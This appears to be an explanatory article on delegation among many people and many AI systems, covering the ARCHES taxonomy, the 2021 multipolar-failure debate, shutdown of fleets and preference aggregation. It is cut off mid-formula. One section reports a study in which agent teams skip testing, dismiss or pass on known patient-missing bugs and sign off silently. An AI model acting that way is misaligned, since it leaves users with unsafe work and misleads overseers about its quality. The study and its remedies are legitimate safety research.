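# Delegation among many people and many AI systems, and the 2021 debate on multipolar failure

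## Background: intent alignment, multipolar futures and the people in the debate

Much of the early technical research on the dangers of advanced AI studied the simplest form of delegation, in which one person hands a task to one AI system and the worry is that the system will do something the person did not want. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) classified delegation by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. They argued that solutions for one person and one system would probably not be enough to keep humanity safe.

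In March 2021 Critch illustrated the worry with stories in which automated companies, trading with one another, cause human extinction although no single person or machine is responsible. Several researchers, including Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Vanessa Kosoy, replied that the stories could happen only if AI systems failed the people they work for. The argument that followed, mostly in comment threads, is the debate on multipolar failure.

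### Principals, agents and existential risk

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. When a client hires a lawyer, the client is the principal. The lawyer may have other aims and knows things the client does not, so the client can end up badly served. For an AI system, the principal is the person or institution it acts for. Critch and Krueger call the principal a "stakeholder". They count a company or government as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough that an AI system could treat it as one person, but they leave open when that condition holds.

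In AI research, "agent" also means anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Critch and Krueger try not to depend on that idea. They define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that would limit humanity's prospects about as drastically. Daniel Filan gave roughly this definition when he interviewed Christiano in December 2021 for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. Christiano accepted it but said he drew no sharp line, and instead thought about the fraction of humanity's potential that people should expect to lose. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, after accounting for the chance that the failure never happens. Critch and Krueger considered only extinction, reasoning that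 it is fairly concrete and that nearly everyone agrees it matters.

### Intent alignment

The most important term in the debate comes from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano later called this intent alignment, to separate it from broader uses of "alignment". In the debate, "single-single" or "1-to-1" alignment means intent alignment between one system and one principal.

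Christiano explains intent alignment with the example of a human assistant who buys apples for an employer, not knowing that the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because they were trying to get what the employer wanted, even though they were mistaken about what that was. If they also got lost on the way and came home with bruised fruit, they would be a poor assistant but still an aligned one. An assistant who knows the employer prefers oranges but buys apples because the grocer pays a commission is misaligned, even if the errand goes smoothly.

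So the definition concerns motive. Knowing more about the employer's tastes would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. An aligned assistant would also try to ask questions only when the employer would want to be asked, weighing how much the choice matters, how likely the current guess is to be right and how annoying an interruption would be. The assistant could misjudge that too.

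The mistakes can be large, and Christiano's own list of things an aligned AI might do by accident includes building an unaligned one. Good results therefore require ability as well as the right motive, and they also depend on what the principal wants and what everyone else is doing. Suppose every household in a town sends a loyal, capable assistant to the same market shortly before closing time. Each assistant drives to get there first, the only road jams, and nobody gets any fruit. Every household would have preferred an agreement to stagger the trips. Much of the 2021 debate is about whether assistants this capable would let something similar happen on a larger scale when they could talk to each other first.

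Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. Christiano thought it a mistake to equate this with the objective that developers trained the system on, since evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet people do not try to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even harder to define. The distinction between error and disloyalty is also unclear. A system that infers its owner's wishes from the owner's behaviour, using a bad theory of how people behave, could get those wishes completely wrong and act on its mistake very skilfully. It is hard to say whether such a system is still trying to do what its owner wants, and the same difficulty arises when the debaters ask whether Critch's automated companies are aligned with their boards.

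Other writers use "alignment" more broadly. In 2020, Critch and Krueger used it to mean ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of some other entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. They also stipulated that an AI technology too powerful for humanity to stop counts as misaligned if humans cannot survive its deployment. By this definition, an unstoppable AI technology that makes the Earth unlivable is always misaligned. Christiano's narrower definition leaves open whether aligned systems could make the Earth unlivable, so it is the one to use in discussing this debate.

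### Outer and inner alignment, and the alignment tax

Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the principal wants. If the objective is only a proxy, a system can score well on it without doing what the principal wants. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure the trained system pursues the training objective, since a system with another goal may score just as well during training.

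The alignment tax is the disadvantage, in money, speed or ability, of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one for the same work. If a company can run its purchasing department with an unaligned system for $100 an hour, and an equally skilled aligned system costs $105, the tax is 5 percent. A company with no rivals can easily pay that, but one whose rivals refuse to pay it has thinner margins than they do and may be tempted to stop. Technical research can lower the tax, and laws or agreements can ensure that everyone pays it. Much of the disagreement over Critch's stories is about how large the tax would be and whether competition would leave anyone able to bear it.

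### Unipolar and multipolar futures

In a unipolar future, one AI-enabled power dominates the world, while in a multipolar future several such powers, which might be states, companies or alliances of them, coexist and none dominates. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) treats this distinction as separate from the speed of the "take-off", the period in which AI comes to transform the world. All of his stories are multipolar. Some unfold slowly and others in little more than a year, and he asks readers not to dwell on the difference.

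The number of powers is also separate from the number of AI systems. A world government that ran a million systems would be unipolar. The critics of Critch's stories, too, were picturing many systems. In his interview with Filan, Christiano described a world of 10 billion humans and perhaps 100 billion AI systems of human-level ability, and compared it to having ten bad employees for every living person. The danger in his picture comes from the employees being bad, while in Critch's it comes largely from competition among their employers.

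### From the 2020 report to the stories of 2021

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced Andrew Critch and David Krueger's report "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)" on 30 May 2020. The report examines how twenty-nine directions of AI research might affect human survival, and groups them by whether one or several humans delegate to one or several AI systems. Critch and Krueger did not set out to show that extinction was likely, and they declined to rank the research directions.

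Six months later, Critch did rank research areas. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) judged how much contributing to each of several established fields of AI research, or learning from it, would help to reduce existential risk. He had formed these views mostly through writing the 2020 report. The post appeared on 19 November 2020 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where many AI safety researchers publish informally. In it he made the claim, startling for that audience, that contributions to AI alignment were "generally unhelpful to existential safety".

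Christiano objected in the comments. He wrote that if researchers solved alignment for one person and one system, there were obvious ways to extend the solution. Firms and governments could use the same techniques, and AI systems representing individual people could deal with each other in markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, and he wanted to know which remaining risks were the biggest and which of those technical research could reduce.

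On 31 March 2021, Critch published the post on multipolar failure, which supplied some of the missing detail. He introduced it as a sequel to the November post, which had stressed the importance of settings with many people and many AI systems "but without concrete extinction scenarios". The next day he answered Christiano's earlier comment. Critch wrote that giving everyone a loyal AI system would increase each person's agency, but would not by itself make society healthier or better able to survive. He thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

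A week later, on 7 April, Christiano (2021) published a catastrophe story of his own, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post, which he thought similar in many ways, reminded him to publish it. Christiano made alignment somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, so the story is not a forecast. He guessed that it sat around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also assumed that inner alignment would be a surprisingly small problem, which is why the word "outer" is in the title.

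### The participants

Critch was a research scientist at CHAI. He had earlier been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, and an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. He listed easing race dynamics between companies and nations that develop AI as one of his research interests. Krueger, his co-author on the 2020 report, was at MILA, the machine learning institute in Montréal.

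Christiano received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually led the team on aligning language models. He left shortly before the debate began, and by the end of 2021 he was at the Alignment Research Center, a new non-profit. Shulman was a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Critch and Krueger had cited his 2010 work to support one of their premises, that powerful AI could make the Earth uninhabitable for humans in many ways. Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, worked on the mathematical theory of learning agents. Rohin Shah had studied at Berkeley, where he belonged to CHAI, and had recently moved to the AI company DeepMind. He also wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research, and commented on both sets of stories.

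These people all thought that AI might destroy humanity, and Critch and Christiano had helped found the same mathematics summer camp for high school students. The critics did not think alignment would remove every danger. Christiano told Filan that he expected many risks from AI besides misalignment, including the risk that a society that leaves most of its thinking to machines will change its views about what is good in ways its members would not have wanted.

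They also didn't dispute that a well-meaning system can cause a disaster through incompetence, or that reckless people can cause one even with perfectly loyal machines. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe like the one in Critch's stories could still happen if every AI system tried to do what its principal wanted and the humans were competent.

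## Four kinds of delegation, and why one human with one system may not stay that way

The labels in Critch and Krueger's classification of delegation date from 2018, when Critch started using them in a course on AI safety at Berkeley because he noticed his students switching between kinds of scenario without saying which one they meant. He recalled this in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a podcast interview about the report.

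### The four cases

The number of humans always comes first in the label.

- Single/single delegation: a single human stakeholder delegates to a single AI system, which may pursue one objective or several.
- Single/multi delegation: a single human stakeholder delegates to multiple AI systems.
- Multi/single delegation: multiple human stakeholders delegate to a single AI system.
- Multi/multi delegation: multiple human stakeholders delegate to multiple AI systems.

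A hospital could encounter all four kinds of delegation. In single/single delegation, the manager of its operating theatres, who has the final say on scheduling, might delegate the weekly timetable to one AI assistant. The assistant may still do badly, such as by booking a long operation late on a Friday for a surgeon who has to leave early, but there is only one person to satisfy and one system to correct.

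The manager then adds a system that plans the nurses' shifts, which makes the case single/multi. The theatre assistant moves six hip replacements to Friday because the surgeons are free. The shift assistant gives most of the nurses the same Friday off because they have just worked two weekends. Either plan would be fine if the other were different, but together they leave too few nurses for the operations to go ahead, even though nobody in the hospital disagrees.

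Suppose the hospital had kept one assistant but let the surgeons, the nurses and the finance office all instruct it. In this multi/single case, the surgeons want long blocks of theatre time, the nurses want predictable shifts, and the finance office wants every theatre in use. Even a system that understood each group perfectly would have to favour some wishes over others.

An example of multi/multi delegation is a hospital where the surgery and emergency departments each have their own AI assistant and share ten intensive care beds. Each department needs four beds on an ordinary day and seven on a bad one. If each assistant tries to reserve seven beds to be safe, the first to book gets seven and the other gets three. On an ordinary day, one department then turns a patient away while three of the other's beds are empty. If the departments had shared the beds as needed, every patient would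 have had one and two would have been left over.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

In each of the four cases, Critch and Krueger ask about three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving the system, especially when people can't understand or instruct it in the normal way.

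The theatre manager uses comprehension when she predicts that the assistant will treat a cancelled appointment as a free slot, and instruction when she tells it to put children first on the morning list. She would use control if the timetable stopped making sense and the assistant didn't respond to her corrections, so she switched it off and went back to the whiteboard. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that information passes from the delegate to the person delegating in comprehension, and the other way in instruction. Control is for when that communication has failed and the person has to take the task back.

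The boundary between instruction and control is a little arbitrary, since pulling the plug could be described as an instruction that the laws of physics carry out. Critch and Krueger separate the two because pulling the plug can override every other channel. They also point out that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and no plug that anyone could lawfully pull.

Critch and Krueger deliberately defined all three as abilities of people. That way they did not have to treat AI systems as agents, and they kept attention on the humans who are answerable for what they delegate.

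The abilities become harder to define as more people are involved. A surgeon may know that the assistant treats cancellations as free slots, while a nurse knows that it overlooks shifts swapped by telephone. Together they know enough to foresee a bad week, but only if they talk. In the interview, Critch asked whether a group understands a system when each member does, or whether the members must also be able to hold a productive meeting about it. A similar question applies to control. Some systems might need an off switch that any one stakeholder can use, while others might need one that works only when all stakeholders agree.

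### Why "delegation" and not "alignment"

Much of the research on single/single delegation was already called alignment. Critch and Krueger did not use alignment as their organising idea because, although it is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, it is much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with several people who want different things. Having several systems adds another ambiguity, because a set of systems could count as aligned when each one serves its own principal, or only when the whole set does.

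The two departments' assistants were each intent-aligned, because each was trying to do what its own department wanted. But together they turned away a patient whom both departments would have wanted the hospital to treat. We can describe this arrangement as "delegation" without first deciding whether to call it aligned.

In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, jbkjr, a blogger outside the group, welcomed the choice of words and admitted to having assumed, without examining the idea, that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. The post quotes an interview in which Critch imagines many people with many AI systems, with some of the people rapidly getting poor and others rapidly getting rich. In that case, one could say only that the technology is "aligned for some of them". Critch thought it was important to debate whether such technology is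 aligned, but he also thought people could ask whether AI had led to human extinction without settling that debate.

According to jbkjr, single/single delegation is essentially the alignment problem. That is true if alignment means getting one system to serve one person well, but not if it means intent alignment, which concerns only the system's motive. Successful single/single delegation requires intent alignment, competence, and enough comprehension and control to cope when either of the first two fails. A critic who grants Critch a world of intent-aligned systems is therefore conceding less than a world where single/single delegation works.

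### When a hospital is one human, and when a thousand copies are one system

The labels depend on counting, and neither humans nor AI systems are always easy to count.

The number of stakeholders depends partly on who is allowed to instruct the assistant. The hospital was organised enough to count as a single stakeholder while every request went through the theatre manager. It no longer counted as one once the surgeons, the nurses and the finance office could instruct the assistant directly, even though the same people worked there and had the same disagreements.

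Sending every order through one person does not fully solve the problem. Critch and Krueger consider a committee that elects a delegate to pass on its instructions. If the instructions are vague, the system may have to work out what the committee would have decided, including whose opinion carries most weight. When the theatre manager writes "keep Fridays light", she may be passing on a complaint from the nurses or a budget cut from the finance office, and each would need a different timetable. Treating an institution as one person probably works best when the stakes are low, but the taxonomy is meant for very powerful systems. The automated companies in Critch's later stories raise the same difficulty, since each answers to a board with several members.

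The general definition of an AI system is so broad that all the computers in the world could count as one, so Critch and Krueger use a narrower idea, operational separation, to tell systems apart. Units are operationally separate when each runs on its own physical or virtual hardware, a lot of information flows between its own sensors, processors and actuators, and relatively little flows between it and the other units. They give no threshold, so this is a matter of degree. They preferred this approach to treating a whole fleet as one agent because the single-agent view would hide the hard part, which is deciding how to divide the work and how much freedom to give each unit.

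By this test, a thousand copies of one language model, each answering a different user, are a thousand systems. But they share their flaws. If both hospital departments had bought the same assistant, each copy might reserve seven beds for the same reason at the same moment. Critch and Krueger suggest that it could help if a system took into account that it may have copies. They compare it to a voter who is tempted to stay at home because his candidate looks safe, then realises that thousands of like-minded supporters are reasoning the same way. An assistant that reasoned like this could foresee that the two copies would try to reserve fourteen beds when there are only ten.

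The number of systems also seems to depend on which human ability is in question. A thousand copies are close to one system for comprehension, because engineers who study one copy learn about all of them. They are also close to one for control, if the developer runs them all and can withdraw them together. But they count as a thousand systems for predicting what happens when they compete for beds. The answer is even less clear once users modify their copies, and Critch and Krueger suspect that a yes-or-no idea of "the same system" might not be enough.

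### How the research directions divide

Critch and Krueger arranged their twenty-nine research directions by the four cases and the three abilities. The table shows how many directions fall under each combination.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
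| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

The twelve directions for single/single delegation include making systems transparent, teaching them people's preferences, and designing ways to shut them down safely. The four directions for multi/multi delegation include deciding which research groups need outside oversight and finding stable arrangements between humans and machines in which humans are not destroyed or replaced.

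Critch and Krueger expected discoveries about simple cases to help with complicated ones, so they listed each direction at the earliest place where it applied, even if it would also be useful later. The totals therefore don't measure importance. Work on transparency, for example, appears under single/single comprehension, though a committee overseeing a system would need it too. This is also why multi/single comprehension has just one entry, a method for letting the committee discuss the system in private. Single/multi control has no entries because Critch and Krueger did not identify any research there that people could start on, though they did describe problems, such as what it means to shut down a system that has already sent its code to another.

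Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) extended the scheme to cases with no humans. He labelled each of ten existing research fields with the simplest social arrangement it applies to. Zero/single covered the study of how systems cope with conditions unlike those of their training, and the mathematical theory of agents. Zero/multi covered multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems by trial and error in a shared environment. Of the other seven fields, four were single/single, two were multi/single and one was multi/multi. He also defined a single/multi category but put no field in it.

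The zero-human rows describe how researchers set up a problem rather than delegation, since they include nobody to delegate. Researchers can test whether a hospital timetable program still works in a flu epidemic, or train two such programs to trade beds in a simulation, without specifying whose wishes the programs serve. Once a hospital uses the program, people are delegating to it.

### The multiplicity thesis

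The taxonomy alone does not show that single/single research is insufficient, because the other three cases might never matter much if one powerful system serving one person could stay that way. In their multiplicity thesis, Critch and Krueger argue that it would not. They claim that soon after people develop ways for one human stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, "incentives will likely exist" for other stakeholders to acquire a share of control, for others to copy the system's abilities, or both. They were thinking especially of systems that are prepotent or nearly so. Prepotent AI is technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop, even if everyone agreed to try.

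The thesis is about incentives, so it could be true of a world in which something held those incentives in check. It rests on four claims about what people would do:

- Outsiders would want to own or share control of the system because it could have so much impact.
- The creators might fall out over how to use it, especially if they had not expected to succeed and so had never discussed the matter.
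- The creators could make money by duplicating the system and selling it.
- Other research groups, seeing what the system can do, would want to reproduce it.

Delegation involves more humans if outsiders gain a share of control or the creators fall out. Sales and imitation produce more systems. Sales alone would be enough for multi/multi delegation, since every buyer is a new human with a new system. All four claims can be compared with what happened to the most advanced AI systems between 2020 and 2026.

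Outsiders did seek influence. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and took an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Amazon and Google later bought stakes in Anthropic, and in 2024 the European Union passed a law on AI with duties for the developers of general-purpose models. But few of these outsiders gained a share in operating the system. An investor can put pressure on a developer and a regulator can fine it, but neither normally holds a key that the model needs to run. Outsiders had the predicted motive, but the multi/single arrangement that should have followed has been uncommon.

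The creators did fall out at OpenAI. A group who had left the company founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The company had looked like one stakeholder, but its board, chief executive, staff and a large investor all wanted different things. Critch and Krueger expected quarrelling creators to become several stakeholders in one system. These events fit their reasoning well, except that Anthropic's founders built their own system, so the quarrel also increased the number of systems.

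The claim about sales has held up best. OpenAI began selling access to its language models in June 2020, within weeks of the report's announcement. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute that September, Critch imagined OpenAI summarising customers' emails for Microsoft. He observed that responsibility would already be divided among the customers for what they asked, OpenAI for the summary, and Microsoft for what it did next. Such arrangements are now routine. However, most developers rent out their models instead of handing over copies. The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can change or withdraw the service, so control is much more centralised than "duplicate and sell" suggests. The exception is models whose developers publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama, because nobody can recall those copies.

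AI developers quickly matched one another's advances. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about a year both Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. By 2026 several companies in the United States and China were competing at or near the frontier, and no developer had kept an important ability to itself for long.

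So more people and more systems did become involved, and quickly. We can't tell from this record whether the same would be true of a system that nobody could stop. A company with an AI system far better at research than any rival's might earn more by using it than by selling it, and might also want to hide it. Some people instead conclude from the multiplicity thesis that the first powerful system should be strong enough to prevent anyone from building a second. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this was logically valid but that "politically and socially, I think it's crazy". He reasoned that building such a system takes a big team, which will probably include people who do not want to take over the world. He also said that ten laboratories all working on a safe takeover would worry him, since one might wrongly conclude that it had succeeded. He made an exception for armed force,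 since governments that militarised AI could concentrate power on a large scale.

### Would ordinary coordination be enough?

Even if many people and systems become involved, researchers may not need to prepare for it in advance, because people already have laws, treaties and markets for dealing with each other. Critch and Krueger described an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether these would be enough, then proposed a third, precautionary view.

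On the optimistic view, people who had good single/single delegation could coordinate their use of it by non-technical means. They could agree never to build prepotent AI, or to make sure that it was safe. The main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned the production of chlorofluorocarbons. Scientists discovered in 1973 that these chemicals damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the treaty in 1987. Critch and Krueger also mention the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community without a formal hierarchy that developed and governs the protocols computers use to exchange data.

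Both succeeded, but on easier problems. A few manufacturers made most of the chlorofluorocarbons, and they expected to have substitutes. Internet protocols are easier still, because a computer that ignores the common standard cannot exchange data with the rest, so everyone gains by complying. But someone who breaks an agreement to hold back powerful AI might gain a great deal. Fourteen years is also a long time in AI. In 2012, fourteen years before 2026, neural networks were just starting to win competitions at recognising photographs.

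The pessimistic view is that people might struggle to use powerful single/single systems safely together unless researchers had prepared technical solutions. The main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Critch and Krueger attribute it to automated trading systems used by competing firms, none of which wanted the crash. If AI let such programs affect each other in more ways, the unexpected effects might be much larger. They also cite the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and poison gas but had not worked out tactics suited to them.

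The flash crash also gives some reason for optimism. US regulators later found that prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares. In the taxonomy's terms, this was multi/multi control, and it was crude, easy to apply and effective. But it worked because trading in that contract went through a single exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Companies that deal with each other directly, across many countries and industries, have no central point where they could all be stopped.

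Critch and Krueger also support the pessimistic view with a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people become able to think a thousand times faster than they can today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if polluting industries sped up the most, they could ruin the environment before anyone reacted, and the upheaval could tempt many groups to seize power by force. The spread of powerful AI assistants might be destabilising in a similar way. The thought experiment is a much stronger warning about an abrupt arrival of powerful AI than about a gradual one. If people's thinking sped up gradually over fifty years, courts and legislatures would have time to notice the problems and could use the faster thinking themselves.

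Critch and Krueger did not say which view was correct. They thought pessimism is most useful when it prevents what it predicts, so they offered a value judgement, which they called multi/multi preparedness, instead of a forecast. They wrote that it is wise to think in technical detail about the challenges of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. An optimist could accept this as a precaution. The judgement alone does not settle the harder question of how much effort to take from other work.

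### How progress on one-to-one delegation could do harm

Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on simple cases usually helps research on complicated ones, but deploying the results can do harm if it puts people into a complicated case before anyone understands it. They therefore deny that more single/single research is good whatever else people do.

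In their account of how this could happen, researchers make a breakthrough in single/single delegation while multi/multi delegation remains poorly understood. Companies then release several systems, each meant to serve a different stakeholder. The systems immediately begin to affect one another, which their designers and testers had not planned for. In the hospital example, neither department would have let an unreliable assistant reserve intensive care beds. Once the assistants become reliable, both departments buy one, so the improvement leads to the shortage. A hospital would notice and correct the mistake within weeks. Societies generally learn from premature deployment in this way, but they could not learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

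Good single/single methods can backfire in other ways. They could make competing developers more willing to rush ahead, or lead people to hand over so many tasks that their own abilities decay. They could also set misleading precedents, such as "just turn it off", which is sound advice for a simple machine but not for a system that distributes a country's food.

Critch made the point about timing more strongly in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. He argued that nobody can sell a powerful system that won't do what its users want, so such systems will enter the economy as soon as researchers solve single/single alignment, and by then it will be too late to prepare for living with many of them. He had a sense of déjà vu because alignment researchers had long warned those making AI more capable that they would run out of time to align it, and he was now giving alignment researchers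 the same warning.

He still saw a point in single/single work, because larger arrangements are made up of single/single delegation and designing them requires understanding it. He considered it reasonable to study single/single delegation for that purpose, although he preferred to work on the larger arrangements directly.

Later events support part of this argument, since partial progress on getting one system to serve one user helped AI systems spread to very many people. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on human judgements, which they meant as a contribution to safety. People compare two samples of a system's behaviour, and training steers the system towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI used a version of this method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which follows requests. ChatGPT's success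 after November 2022 set off a race among developers.

But deployment began before alignment was solved. ChatGPT went on sale while it still invented facts and users could still talk it out of its rules, and customers bought it anyway. That makes Critch's deadline earlier than he suggested, because useful but unreliable systems can spread before single/single delegation works well. Early deployment also gives people some practice with many imperfect systems before much stronger ones arrive. Delaying single/single research until multi/multi research caught up would lose some of that practice, and might make the change more like the sudden jump in the thought experiment.

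## Problems that appear only with several people or several systems

A company that can delegate well to one AI system may not be able to manage ten by doing the same thing ten times. A system that serves one person well also may not serve a committee well.

### Shutting down many systems at once

A good shutdown procedure for a single system pauses the work safely and hands it to a person or a backup. Critch and Krueger point out that procedures which are safe separately may be unsafe together. A hospital can cope when one doctor is off sick, but not when every doctor is. Suppose a hospital has eight AI ward assistants, each of which hands its work to the duty manager when it is switched off, and each handover takes fifteen minutes. Switching off one assistant is harmless. If all eight are switched off at once, the manager needs two hours to take over, and some wards have nobody in charge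 in the meantime.

An incomplete shutdown can be just as dangerous. Pilots can normally take off safely, but not when the air traffic controllers have stopped work, so anything that stops the controllers should stop the pilots too. In the hospital, the assistant that checks prescriptions might shut down while the one that dispenses medicines keeps running. The dispensing assistant would do exactly what it did the day before, but patients would get unchecked drugs.

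Something similar to the first problem happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), cars stopped in the road or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and Waymo suspended the service until the next evening. A commentator at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first, which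 is hard for an operator that treats every car as independent.

The confirmation check probably makes a single car safer, but it caused trouble when much of the fleet needed it at once. One company ran all the cars, though, and could take them off the road.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

A team of AI agents can also do worse than a single agent when nothing interrupts it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to one agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the basic team, a project manager split each task among eight coders, who could not message each other. All nine agents worked for the same user towards the same goals.

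In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient.

The researchers deliberately made it impossible to catch 95 percent of sepsis cases on a budget of $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would catch just over 95 percent of cases but cost $1,445 per patient. The budget paid for only 14 treatments, so the agents had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

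The teams generally accepted more missed cases than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the two less capable models. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result from the other, or from tests of the single agent.

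Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else, and had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents wrote that another agent should deal with the problem, some argued that it did not need fixing, and some signed off on their own part without comment.

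On average across the five models, the single agent's programs scored 24 points higher than the team's. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap. This is a statistical association, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for a statistically insignificant 16 percent of the gap, most of which remains unexplained.

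Several natural remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, reviews of each coder's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' scores by 32 points on average, which more than closed the gap. The safety lead got the agents to test and repair the program. The written requirements did not increase testing, but they seem to have made the coders more cautious.

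It is debatable whether every agent in these teams was intent-aligned. A coder that sees the program missing patients but keeps quiet because the fault is in someone else's part may be following its instructions faithfully. A critic could reply that an agent that wanted what the user wanted would speak up. The study also can't show how common such gaps are, since the researchers chose two programming tasks on which earlier work had already found one. The remedy was easy to apply because one user controlled the whole team.

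### Adding up what several people want

When several principals share one system, somebody has to decide how much each principal's wishes count. Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the person prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would be better for one principal without being worse for another.

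In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the classic result on combining such preferences. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if the individuals and the planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects unanimous preferences, then the planner's evaluation must be utilitarian, meaning that the planner multiplies each person's utility by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

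Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the problem with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot gives Alice's values a weight of *w* and Bob's a weight of 1 − *w*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*w*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*), and halving it scores 20. Halving is best when *w* is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the person with the larger weight gets the whole cake.

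Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Critch's earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), notes that a machine that served only one of the two people would also be Pareto optimal. Bob would be unlikely to help pay for a machine that ignored him. A workable agreement has to give each principal at least as much as they could get without it.

### Principals who expect different things

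Critch and Russell showed that fixed weights are no longer enough when the principals have different beliefs. Suppose that, before anyone has seen the cake, Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it by telling the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from halving it. No robot with fixed weights could give them both an expected 27, because it would have no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one.

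The general rule is that after making observations *o*, the machine should choose the action *a* that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o,a] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o,a]$$

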